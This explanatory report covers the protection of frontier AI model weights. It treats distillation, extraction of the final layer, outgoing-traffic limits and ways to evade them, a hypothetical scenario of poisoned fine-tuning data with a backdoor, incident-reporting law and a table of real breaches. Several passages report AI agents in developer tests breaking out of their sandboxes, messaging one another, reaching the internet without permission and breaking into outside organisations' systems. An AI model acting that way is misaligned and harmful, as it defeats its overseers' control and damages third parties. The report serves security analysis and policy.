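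In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That September, US agencies said six China-based companies had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

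Anthropic's numbers average about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer could reach in a few weeks. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company considers a distillation attack successful if the attacker obtains roughly 10,000 transcripts and the resulting model shows a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology. At 670 exchanges each, 15 accounts would meet the transcript threshold.

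Since Anthropic can't reliably spot the accounts, it also tries to make the answers less useful for training. It shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original. On Claude Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases the text Claude writes between its uses of other software. Anthropic tested this by fine-tuning models on the altered transcripts. The alterations reduced how much the models improved at coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. The company concedes that the defences are "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

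Distillation normally reveals none of the original weights, but a model's outputs can expose a small part of them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and others recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. This layer turns a fairly short list of numbers into a score for every possible next token. This leaves a pattern in the scores, from which an attacker can work out the length of the list and, with enough queries, the layer itself, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. OpenAI and Google later restricted access to the scores. The attack did not recover the other layers, which hold most of a model's weights.

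Someone distilling a model has to keep using the developer's service, pays for each answer unless the access is stolen, and ends up with an imitation. The developer can make distillation slower and more expensive even after it starts. But Anthropic notes that stealing the weights becomes more attractive as other ways of getting a model's abilities become harder.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report on securing weights sorts 38 attack routes into nine groups. Attackers can run their own code on a developer's machines, steal credentials, weaken access controls, or bypass them. They can exploit features specific to AI systems, tap into data or networks, enter a building, or compromise a supplier. They can also recruit, bribe or threaten an employee.

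The number of routes favours the attacker. If an attacker tries all 38, and each has an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^38, or about 54%. RAND therefore judges a developer's security as a whole, by the strongest attacker the developer would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
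| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

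The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold between levels 4 and 5. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 would require help from governments and technology that did not yet exist.

The OpenAI intruder seems to have been a private individual, and level 3 security, or even level 2, should probably have stopped the intrusion. Ding is harder to place because level 3 is supposed to cover insiders, but he was also trying to benefit from the Chinese government's support for technology companies. If a foreign intelligence service had recruited and trained him, he would belong at level 4 or 5.

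### What developers claim, and who has checked

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it protects its most capable models against most attackers outside governments, including criminal groups and corporate spies. The report lists ten controls. For example, a second employee must approve access to the weights, and only approved software can run on staff computers. The most privileged users must log in again every hour. Anthropic also rejects sensitive operations from outside approved networks, so a stolen employee credential should not work on the thief's own machines.

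Three kinds of attacker are explicitly out of scope:

- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic
- about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state
- "sophisticated insiders", which includes any insider who can request even temporary access to systems that process the weights

The last exclusion is surprisingly broad. Many of the employees best placed to steal the weights must fall under it, even if they have no special skill in espionage. RAND's level 3 covers insiders, so Anthropic's stated aim looks slightly lower than level 3 in this respect.

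The August report keeps the exclusions for states and sophisticated insiders, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic says in the report that no leading developer can yet stop such attackers. The claim is credible for Anthropic itself, but the company has limited knowledge of its rivals' security. Anthropic also republished the ten controls but blacked out caveats to six of them, and readers can't tell which six.

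In December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, gives a slightly harsher summary, placing both companies below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official, also told the *Financial Times* that neither company fully meets level 3, according to Ynet.

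Even a developer at security level 3 should not expect to keep out skilled government hackers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic replied that it needs to invest more and that protecting the best models from states requires cooperation with government. OpenAI said it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools, but ProtoThema does not report OpenAI claiming a particular level.

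Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND security levels, as high as level 4 in some cases, for models with certain dangerous abilities.

The reviewers' names, methods and full findings are not public. Anthropic says it has tried to align its programme with SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two common standards for company security. An auditor can check a company against them, but neither specifies how strong an attacker the weights must withstand. The public has a detailed description from Anthropic, a much vaguer one from OpenAI, and a rating from unnamed reviewers. Together these suggest a level near 3, and no named independent reviewer has endorsed a higher one.

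### Thirteen minutes or nine days

The first control on Anthropic's list limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy a terabyte in about 13 minutes, before anyone had read the first alert. At 10 megabits a second, the same transfer would take a little over nine days.

The extra time helps only if someone is watching for the transfer. If the security team has a 20% chance of noticing it each day, the chance of noticing it within nine days is 1 − 0.8^9, or about 87%. The developer can then cut the connection, leaving the thief with only part of the model, which is usually worth far less than the whole.

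Smaller files weaken this defence. A terabyte holds about 500 billion weights at the usual two bytes each. If a thief compresses each weight to half a byte, as people often do to run models on cheaper hardware, the file shrinks to 250 gigabytes. Sending it out then takes 2.3 days, and the chance of detection falls to about 40%. The compressed model would be slightly worse, but people were keen to use miqu, which was also compressed. Developers also make small models that perform nearly as well as their large ones on many tasks, and a thief may settle for one of those.

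A thief can send the weights slowly and hide them in ordinary traffic. A service that sent its users a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, would send roughly 350 gigabytes a day. If the disguised weights made up 1% of that traffic, a terabyte would take about 290 days. The daily chance of detection might be tiny, but the thief would have to keep access for most of a year, and the developer would probably have a better model by then.

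The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic on all routes. A thief who controls 50 machines that can each send 10 megabits a second could copy the weights in about four and a half hours instead of nine days. Developers also need some fast connections to copy new models to the data centres that serve customers, and an employee could bypass the network by using a portable drive. Limits on outgoing traffic are therefore a good second line of defence, but they can't replace controls on who can access the weights.

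### How much security is worth paying for

The argument for level 5 is that a state could gain far more from stealing a model than RAND's level 4 attacker spends, which is up to $10 million. Developing a leading model can take billions, so a government that wanted one would have good reason to try theft first, and to spend far more than the level 4 budget if the first attempt failed. If the model can also find unknown flaws in other countries' computers, the government could use it to attack them. The attacker needs to succeed only once, because the developer can't undo the theft.

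Strong security is expensive and takes people and hardware away from other work. According to Ynet, Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and placed strict limits on its development computers. A developer that accepts such delays alone may fall behind its competitors. Rosen says that stopping state attackers would also require changing supply chains and reducing employees' access to sensitive information.

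Researchers often need to try ideas quickly, and they complain that waiting for a second person's approval or working on an isolated network makes this harder. Such restrictions would also hinder safety researchers who need direct access to a model's weights to study its internal activity. Independent evaluators need access too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, wants them to be able to examine companies' internal systems, which would give those companies more accounts to protect. RAND's proposal to let people run a model without being able to copy it would satisfy many of these users, but not those who have to change the weights.

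Supporters of open release question whether secrecy achieves much. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights are public, beats some closed models at certain tasks, though Moonshot says K3 trails the best ones. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging governments not to ban open weights. They argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, just as Hugging Face needed one when it investigated an intrusion into its own systems.

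This is a good argument against treating every set of weights as a state secret, but it is much weaker for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted because no public model could do the same things. A developer can test a model before deciding whether to publish its weights, and theft takes that decision away. If the thief keeps the model for one government's use, defenders elsewhere gain nothing.

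It would make more sense to base each model's security level on what a thief could do with it than to require level 5 for every model. But level 5 needs special hardware and secure buildings that take years to prepare, and a developer may discover that a model is dangerous only a few weeks before its planned release. If the developer waits until then to start preparing, it will have to store the model under whatever security it already has.

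## How a breach at a leading developer could unfold

No leading developer has confirmed the theft of a closed model's complete weights, or the poisoning of a model that customers were using, so the two scenarios here are partly invented. The developer and suppliers in them are fictional. Most of the steps have happened to real companies, which the text names. The words *no precedent* follow any step that no public case supports.

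### Scenario one: weights copied through a supplier

The developer is a Californian company listed on a US stock exchange. It sells its model in New York and the European Union and has signed the EU's code of practice for such models. A hosting company runs the model for customers in one region, so it has a key to a storage area that contains the model's weights. The developer also keeps 30,000 customer conversations there for testing.

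On Monday 1 March 2027, an attacker logs in to the hosting company with an employee's credentials, as intruders did at Fireworks in October 2026. The attacker finds the developer's key, as Fireworks' intruders found Cursor's. TechTarget reported that Wiz's researchers had reached customers' models at hosting companies by 2024. But in this scenario the key gives access to the complete weights of a leading closed model, which has no precedent.

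The attacker starts copying on 2 March at 10 megabits a second, slowly enough to pass for ordinary traffic, and has the full terabyte by 11 March (*no precedent*). Neither company notices for a month. This is plausible because contractors had a way to reach Anthropic's models for several weeks before an outside tip exposed it. Uber's alerts also failed to go off when an intruder used Fireworks' credentials.

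On Friday 2 April, the hosting company's staff notice that the employee's account has been requesting customers' keys. The company alerts the developer three days later, on Monday 5 April. Fireworks discovered a similar misuse of its internal credentials and also took three days to alert Uber.

The developer must decide how much to shut down. Uber cut its data connections with Fireworks immediately, according to Cybernews. Doing the same here would leave a whole region without the model until another company could host it. That would be justified if the attacker were still copying. The copying ended more than three weeks ago, but the developer doesn't know that. It cancels the key within two hours, as quickly as Anthropic closed the contractors' route, and moves the service to machines it has checked.

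Cancelling one stolen key may not be enough. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that Cursor cancelled the key taken from Fireworks, but the thieves already had another credential that let them publish extensions. The developer therefore replaces every credential that the hosting company held.

On 7 April, the developer announces that someone broke into a supplier and read some conversations, and that it has found no evidence that anyone copied the model. Hugging Face made a comparable statement about tampering in July 2026. The developer's statement is true but weak, because the hosting company deletes its transfer records after 30 days, and those covering the first four days of copying were gone by the time the developer asked for them. The developer could have said that it did not yet know whether anyone had copied the weights. That would have been more informative, but it would have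 alarmed customers and investors much more.

On 28 April, investigators find that the remaining records show a transfer of more than half a terabyte to an unfamiliar address, and they conclude that the attacker has the weights. The developer corrects its statement on 6 May, about a month after the first one, which is as long as Fireworks took. According to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), OpenAI also had to revise its account of the July attack because it found more affected organisations than it had first reported. When a breach involves several companies, each may know only part of what happened. Fortune (2026) noted that Hugging Face's account of the attack had not named Artifactory, one of the products involved.

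Customers see no change in the service, because the original weights are still in place. Those whose conversations were in the storage area have had them stolen, as Notion's users did in the Fireworks breach. The hosting company will probably lose some business, since Notion and Cursor moved their AI traffic away from Fireworks, but it may still do well. Fireworks was worth $17.5 billion in July and, after its breaches, was negotiating new funding at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*.

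The attacker still has the model at the end. The developer can't recall it, just as Meta couldn't recall LLaMA, and can only try to reduce the harm. If the developer had restricted the model because of its hacking ability, it might now offer the model to many more software companies so that they can find flaws in their products before attackers do (*no precedent*). That would also give more people the chance to misuse it. If the attacker works for an intelligence service, the developer may never learn what the attacker does with the model.

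### Scenario two: an altered training input

The same developer hires a firm whose specialists write and grade examples of good code for fine-tuning. In January, an intruder gets into the firm through a compromised software package, as happened at Mercor. The intruder edits 300 of the firm's 60,000 examples instead of copying files, so that the edited examples leave out a security check in one type of program (*no precedent*). Those 300 are only 0.5% of the examples, but researchers have planted backdoors in fine-tuned models with fewer.

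The closest real case is the malicious copy of the Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace. Investigators could compare that copy with Anthropic's original, but the coding firm may not have the original of an edited training example unless it keeps old versions.

The developer fine-tunes its model on the examples in February and releases it in April. The model passes the usual tests, few of which involve writing that type of program, and customers use it for five months without noticing anything (*no precedent*). A missing security check doesn't crash anything, unlike the LiteLLM malware of March 2026, which lasted less than three hours partly because it crashed a researcher's machine.

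In September, a customer's security reviewer finds that the check is missing from 11 of 40 programs and tells the developer (*no precedent*). Outsiders also reported problems with LiteLLM and the misuse of Anthropic's models, but neither case involved a fault in a model's weights.

The developer repeats the test and gets a similar result. It doesn't know the cause, but it can already scan the model's code for the missing check and stop offering the model for that type of program. There is one partial precedent for going further. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" one of the models responsible, according to Fortune, but that model was an internal prototype that no customers used.

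The developer's first statement describes a quality problem in a small share of generated code. Such notices are common. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic explained that three bugs had made Claude's answers worse.

In November, the coding firm discovers that a single account edited all 300 examples in one night, and the developer announces that the fault was probably sabotage (*no precedent*). xAI made a similar announcement in May 2025, when it blamed an unauthorised change to the written instructions of its chatbot, Grok, for the chatbot mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about other subjects. xAI's engineers could read and restore those instructions, but nobody can find a missing security check by reading a model's weights.

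The customers' main problem is the code they already have. If they used the model to write 100,000 programs of this type and a quarter lack the check, they have 25,000 programs to repair. The developer may not know which customers have them, especially if it deleted customers' conversations promptly to protect their privacy. The developer replaces the model in December, but some of the faulty programs stay in use, and nobody identifies the intruder. Fireworks had not identified its second intruder either when it updated its notice in November 2026.

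### Withdrawing, rolling back or retraining

A developer that suspects its model has been tampered with still controls the model, so it has options that it wouldn't have after a theft. For example, it can return to a checkpoint, one of the copies of the weights that developers regularly save during training.

| Choice | Records needed | Main cost | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Which products and customers use it | Service stops | Downloaded copies and work already done |
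| Return to an earlier checkpoint | When the suspect data entered training | Later improvements | Poison from before the checkpoint |
| Retrain without the suspect data | Which data is suspect | Weeks for fine-tuning, often months for pretraining | Poison in data nobody suspected |
| Train the fault away | Examples of the fault | Days or weeks | The same fault in other circumstances |

Withdrawing the model is the fastest choice and requires the least knowledge of the breach. But it is hard on customers who have built products around the model, and it doesn't work if the developer has published the weights. The developer should keep a locked copy of the suspect weights, because deleting them would destroy evidence.

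OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and found that the new version flattered users excessively, though nobody had sabotaged the update. Three days later, it began restoring the previous version. This was fairly easy because OpenAI still had that version and knew which update had caused the problem.

Rolling back a model trained on poisoned pretraining data would be much harder. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through a training run. A checkpoint from a tenth of the way through was trained on about 25 of them, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in experiments, but returning to it means repeating nine-tenths of the run. A checkpoint from the halfway point was trained on 125, roughly the number at which the larger models in those experiments began to respond to the trigger. If all 250 had arrived in one delivery on a known date, the developer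 could return to the last checkpoint before that date with reasonable confidence.

To retrain, the developer also has to know what to leave out, because the same data could produce the same fault. In the second scenario, the developer knows in September that the fault concerns code. It could drop all 60,000 of the firm's examples, but it would lose 59,700 good ones, and the new model would probably be worse at coding. By November, the developer can remove just the 300, but only because the firm recorded who edited which example and when.

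The developer also needs to know which other models learned from the suspect one, because developers often use one model to write or grade training data for the next. Cloud, Le and other researchers showed in 2025 that a model could pass on a preference to another model through seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, if both had started from the same base. A developer that withdrew the suspect model but kept its successors might therefore keep some of the unwanted behavior.

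The fictional developer stops offering the model for the affected programs in September, restores the previous release for coding a week later, and repeats the fine-tuning once it has the list of 300 examples (*no precedent*). The replacement model still needs testing, and a good result would show only that the model includes this particular check.

### Sabotage or accident

The second scenario could easily have ended in September with a bug fix. The developer had found a fault that it could train away, and it had little reason to spend two months asking a supplier for old login records. It might also have preferred not to find out that an embarrassing quality problem was sabotage, because it would then have had to ask what else the intruder had changed.

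Even the 300 examples would not prove much on their own. A contractor might have mistakenly learned to leave out the check and done so 300 times, or secretly used a chatbot that left it out. The best evidence of sabotage is in the firm's records, which show one account changing the work of many contractors in one night, after reviewers had approved it. If the firm had deleted those records, the developer would have only a suspicious pattern in the examples.

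Accidental faults can look like sabotage. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote seriously flawed code in 19% of baseline tests, and in about 27% when the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the cause was more likely to be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line than sabotage. One of the three bugs that Anthropic described in 2025 occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The fault was in the software that ran the model, but a user who had read about gibberish backdoors might have suspected one.

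Such patterns are also hard to find without a specific suspicion. Someone who already suspected the Tibet prompt would need about 430 programs of each kind for an 80% chance of confirming the difference. Without that suspicion, they would have to search many topics, and testing 1,000 harmless ones at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 50 false alarms.

A developer that investigates many oddities should expect most of them to be accidents. Suppose it investigates 200, and one is sabotage. If that one would help an attacker, and so would 5% of the accidents, the developer has about 11 alarming cases, of which about ten are accidents. It would be wrong to announce sabotage on that evidence, but a developer might be tempted to, because being attacked is easier to excuse than being careless.

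### Who must be told, and when

Five sets of rules could apply to a leading developer. They differ mainly in whether somebody has to be hurt first.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", including theft or alteration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority |
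| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that it happened; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority |
| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
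| EU code of practice | The same, plus a serious cybersecurity breach, including copying of weights | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | The same |
| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours from becoming aware, where feasible | The data-protection authority; also the people affected if the risk to them is high |
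| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that a listed company judges material | Four business days after that judgement | The public |

The table has six rows because the code of practice explains how a developer can comply with the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused.

The California and New York laws both cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's SB 53, which the legal publisher Counsel Stack reproduces, lists three other kinds of critical safety incident. The first is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that a model contributes in certain ways to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The second is loss of control of a model, resulting in death or injury. The third is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this,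 in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The 24-hour rule applies only when a developer discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a gang steals the weights and threatens to use them in an attack, the theft is not a critical safety incident on a literal reading, because nobody has been hurt yet. Neither deadline would then apply, though a sensible developer would still call the police.

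California's reporting deadline starts when the incident is discovered. An analysis by the California State Assembly instead describes it as 15 days "of the incident", which a developer could not meet if a theft went unnoticed for a month.

An earlier, broader version of New York's RAISE Act, posted on the State Senate site, covered theft of weights that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if the harm had not happened. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lawmakers dropped this provision from the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 and which brought several definitions closer to California's. The first scenario would probably have met the earlier test.

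California and New York also require large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights. According to a guide to these laws by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, developers must follow their frameworks, and California can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer could therefore be liable for neglecting its own security plan even when it doesn't have to report the resulting theft, though the state would have to learn of the theft some other way.

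An employee might report the breach. California's whistleblower law, *Labor Code section 1107* (Public.Law), defines critical safety incidents more broadly than the state's reporting rules for developers do, and includes theft of weights that leads only to property damage. The broader definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it doesn't add to what the company must report.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, and it presumes that risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The EU's code of practice for these models lists theft of weights as a serious incident, although the Act itself does not. A developer that has signed the code should therefore report a theft even if nobody is hurt, within five days of becoming aware of the breach or considering one reasonably likely.

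The GDPR covers personal data wherever it is stored. Hugging Face reported the 2024 theft of secrets from Spaces to data-protection authorities, according to SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*. It is less clear whether stolen weights count as personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Stealing a model's weights might also be a personal-data breach if someone could extract personal details from them with reasonable effort.

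**US securities rules** on disclosing security incidents apply only to listed companies, but more AI developers are now listed. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq in November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion, and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok, went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The rules cover systems a company uses as well as those it owns, so an incident at a supplier can count. The company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material. The US Attorney General can postpone disclosure, initially for up to 30 days, if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

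The rules also differ on whether a developer must update its report. In both states, a developer "may" file an amended report when it learns more (Counsel Stack and New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). A listed company must amend its filing if important information was missing, and a signatory to the EU code must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

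### The rules applied to scenario one

| Date in 2027 | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| Monday 5 April | The developer learns that someone read customers' conversations |
| Thursday 8 April | GDPR report due |
| Wednesday 28 April | Investigators conclude that the attacker copied the weights |
| Friday 30 April | The developer judges the theft material |
| Monday 3 May | Report to the AI Office due under the EU code |
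| Thursday 6 May | Securities filing due |
| Monday 31 May | Update to the AI Office due if the incident is still unresolved |

The GDPR date assumes that some of the conversations came from people in the EU. The AI Office could argue for an earlier date than 3 May, because the developer knew on 5 April that the attacker had a key to the weights. The words "no evidence" in the first statement might help the developer claim that it did not yet have a reasonable suspicion. It is also hard to say when such an incident is resolved, because the attacker will still have the weights after the developer has repaired everything else.

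Neither California nor New York gets a report, because nobody has been hurt. Suppose the developer learns on Tuesday 14 September that someone used the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, injuring patients. It would then have to report to New York by Friday 17 September and to California by Wednesday 29 September. If more patients were in immediate danger, it would have to tell an appropriate authority by 15 September. But the developer could not recognise that these deadlines applied without knowing that the attackers had used its model.

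The securities filing is the only one of these documents certain to become public. Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and data-protection authorities don't normally publish the reports they receive. If the developer were privately owned, it could tell the AI Office about the weights, tell the affected customers about their conversations, and otherwise say nothing.

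### Events that no rule covers

Some serious incidents trigger none of these duties. A private developer that has not signed the EU code would not have to report the theft of its weights if they contained no personal data and nobody was hurt. Theft of research secrets can also fall outside these duties. The intruder in OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 took no customer information or weights, and OpenAI was not a listed company.

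Unauthorised use of a restricted model, such as the contractors' use of Mythos Preview, isn't access to its weights, so the two state laws' provisions on weight access don't cover it, even if somebody is injured. The EU code might cover it as a serious cybersecurity breach, depending on how the AI Office interprets that phrase.

A developer that can't tell whether its training data was sabotaged or corrupted by accident may not know whether US state law requires it to report a resulting death. In the second scenario, suppose a missing security check lets someone break into a clinic and a patient dies. If an intruder altered the training data, a prosecutor could argue that this was an unauthorised modification of the weights, which the state laws cover. If a careless contractor wrote the bad examples, the death would probably not be reportable in either state. The AI Act covers malfunctions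 as well as attacks, so its reporting duty doesn't depend on which of these happened.

### The case for an ordinary data theft

Both scenarios may overstate thieves' interest in models. Based on incidents so far, the first major breach at a leading developer will probably be an ordinary data theft, in which someone takes customers' details, chats or keys and leaves the model untouched.

In November 2025, an intruder took the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some of OpenAI's business customers from Mixpanel, which analysed how those customers used OpenAI's website. OpenAI found no effects outside Mixpanel's systems and stopped using the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*. At Fireworks, the thieves seem to have mainly wanted to resell access to AI models, and TechRadar describes Uber's data as "added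 value". Wiz concluded that the attackers behind that autumn's wave of breaches, which it called "Black October", wanted credentials, according to TecnoAndroid.

Stealing keys makes more commercial sense than stealing model weights, because a criminal can sell a working key the same day. A terabyte of stolen weights requires expensive hardware and a buyer willing to handle data that the developer and probably several governments are trying to find.

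However, the public record of breaches is a biased sample. Uber had to notify drivers and state authorities because the thieves took licence numbers, but no comparable law would have required it to announce the theft of a model. Even if thefts of weights were fairly common, most publicly known breaches would still involve personal data.

The forecast also fits criminals better than governments. According to ProtoThema, the US National Security Agency warned in December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened some encryption methods, although US authorities said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Foreign intelligence services may already be storing encrypted messages that they hope to read later. Such a service would have a strong reason to steal a model that could help it read them, and no reason to reveal the theft by selling customers' details.

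A theft of names and email addresses alone would also not count as a major breach of an AI model. A mixed theft, like the one at Fireworks, is more likely to count.

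## What the cases show about developers' security

The table compares the main real incidents behind those scenarios. It shows how many days passed between the company learning of an incident and the first public account of it. For Mercor, Mythos Preview and Cursor, the count starts from the attack, so the true delay may be shorter.

| Incident | Entry point | What got out or came under attack | Who noticed | Days to disclosure | Did the first account change? |
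|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff forum, 2023 | Not published | Discussions of technical work | OpenAI | Over 420 | No early account |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Weights shared with researchers | Complete weights | Anyone who saw the posted link | 0 | No |
| Hugging Face Spaces, 2024 | Not published | Customers' keys | Hugging Face | Under 7 | No |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Compromised security scanner | Users' keys and passwords | An outside researcher | 0 | PyPI gives a longer exposure |
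| Mercor, March 2026 | Malicious LiteLLM package | Apparently messages and recordings | Unclear | About 7 | No |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Contractors' access | Use of a restricted model | An outsider | Up to 14 | Yes, it grew |
| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Internet connection left open | Three organisations' systems | Anthropic, after OpenAI's announcement | 7 | Yes, it grew |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Malicious dataset | Internal clusters, keys, five customer datasets | Hugging Face | 3 to 5 | Yes, it grew |
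| Fireworks AI, early October 2026 | Employee's credentials | Keys, personal data, incomplete models | Fireworks | 3 | Yes, it grew |
| Fireworks AI, late October 2026 | Cloud provider | Customers' files | Fireworks | 16 | No |
| Cursor, October 2026 | Key stolen from Fireworks | Coding sessions, staff tools, extension marketplace | Unclear | Up to 9 | Yes, it grew |

A company's first account of an incident is best read as a minimum estimate of its severity. In all five cases where a company later added to its account, the incident proved more serious than it had first seemed.

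Most of the companies disclosed an incident within about two weeks of learning about it, but some took much longer to learn about it. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar, the first breach during Anthropic's tests happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found three breaches. Before that, it had generally checked only a sample of runs. If each breach was a single run, a random 10% sample would have had a 27% chance of including at least one of them.

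OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms before the attack on Hugging Face, but its staff underestimated them. OpenAI says that around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network, and the staff on call decided the test did not have to stop. A week later, the agents overloaded an internal server that supplied software packages. Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it, and they shut it down. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the next day agents got out again through a different flaw.

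OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, about eight weeks after the first of these signs. It now plans to centralise its incident response, which should help more with this problem than adding sensors.

### Stolen keys, suppliers and strangers' files

Nine of the eleven incidents have a known entry point, and all nine were ordinary failures that could also have happened at a bank. LLaMA, Mythos Preview, the first Fireworks intrusion and the attack on Cursor involved stolen keys or access that a company had given to outsiders. LiteLLM, Mercor and the second Fireworks intrusion began with a supplier. Hugging Face opened a stranger's file on a machine that held useful credentials, and someone left an internet connection open in Anthropic's tests. In these nine cases, no one got in by poisoning training data, triggering a backdoor or working out weights from a model's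 answers.

However, the table covers only break-ins, leaks and misuse of access, and many attacks specific to machine learning require none of these. Companies accused of distilling Claude and its rivals opened accounts and asked the models questions. The people who put poisoned chat templates on Hugging Face uploaded them. A table of those attacks would give the opposite impression. The nine cases therefore show how intruders get into AI companies, but not which attacks on AI are most common.

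In two of the incidents, the intruders were AI models, but they also exploited ordinary security mistakes. Claude got into the three organisations through weak passwords and services that required no login, according to Hardwareluxx. OpenAI's agents were able to find unknown flaws, but one of them also collected 14 Hugging Face users' credentials from a public dataset, OpenAI reports.

Such credentials are easy to find. Wiz's *Exposure Report* describes a search of GitHub for keys that leading AI companies had accidentally published. The researchers, Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy, started with the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private companies. They searched old versions of code, deleted copies, records of automated builds and employees' personal repositories. They found working keys or other secrets from 65% of the companies, according to SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies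 Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025).

One unnamed company exposed a key that gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face. Its employees also published keys to an experiment-tracking service, and these keys exposed the training data for many private models. Anyone who found the keys could have stolen models or data without special knowledge of machine learning.

The 65% figure has several weaknesses:

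- Wiz left out companies with no presence on GitHub and does not say how many remained. It can't have been all 50, because 65% of 50 is 32 and a half.
- The list covers private companies, so it says nothing about Google or Meta.
- A company counts as leaking whether it exposed a minor key or a master key, and Wiz did not report that criminals had used any of them.
- Wiz did not run the same search on a group of companies outside AI, so the figure can't show that AI companies are more careless than others.

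Wiz also sells security software, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem. But its researchers confirmed that the keys worked, which is better evidence than most security surveys provide.

Almost half of Wiz's attempts to warn the companies failed to reach them or got no reply. This is worrying because outsiders are often the first to notice a breach. In four of the eleven incidents in the table, an outsider found the problem or prompted the company to look for it.

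### Why quiet tampering would be missing from the table

The incidents that became public were often discovered because of a crash, a large bill or thieves offering the data for sale. Altering a few hundred training examples, as in the second scenario, would cause none of these.

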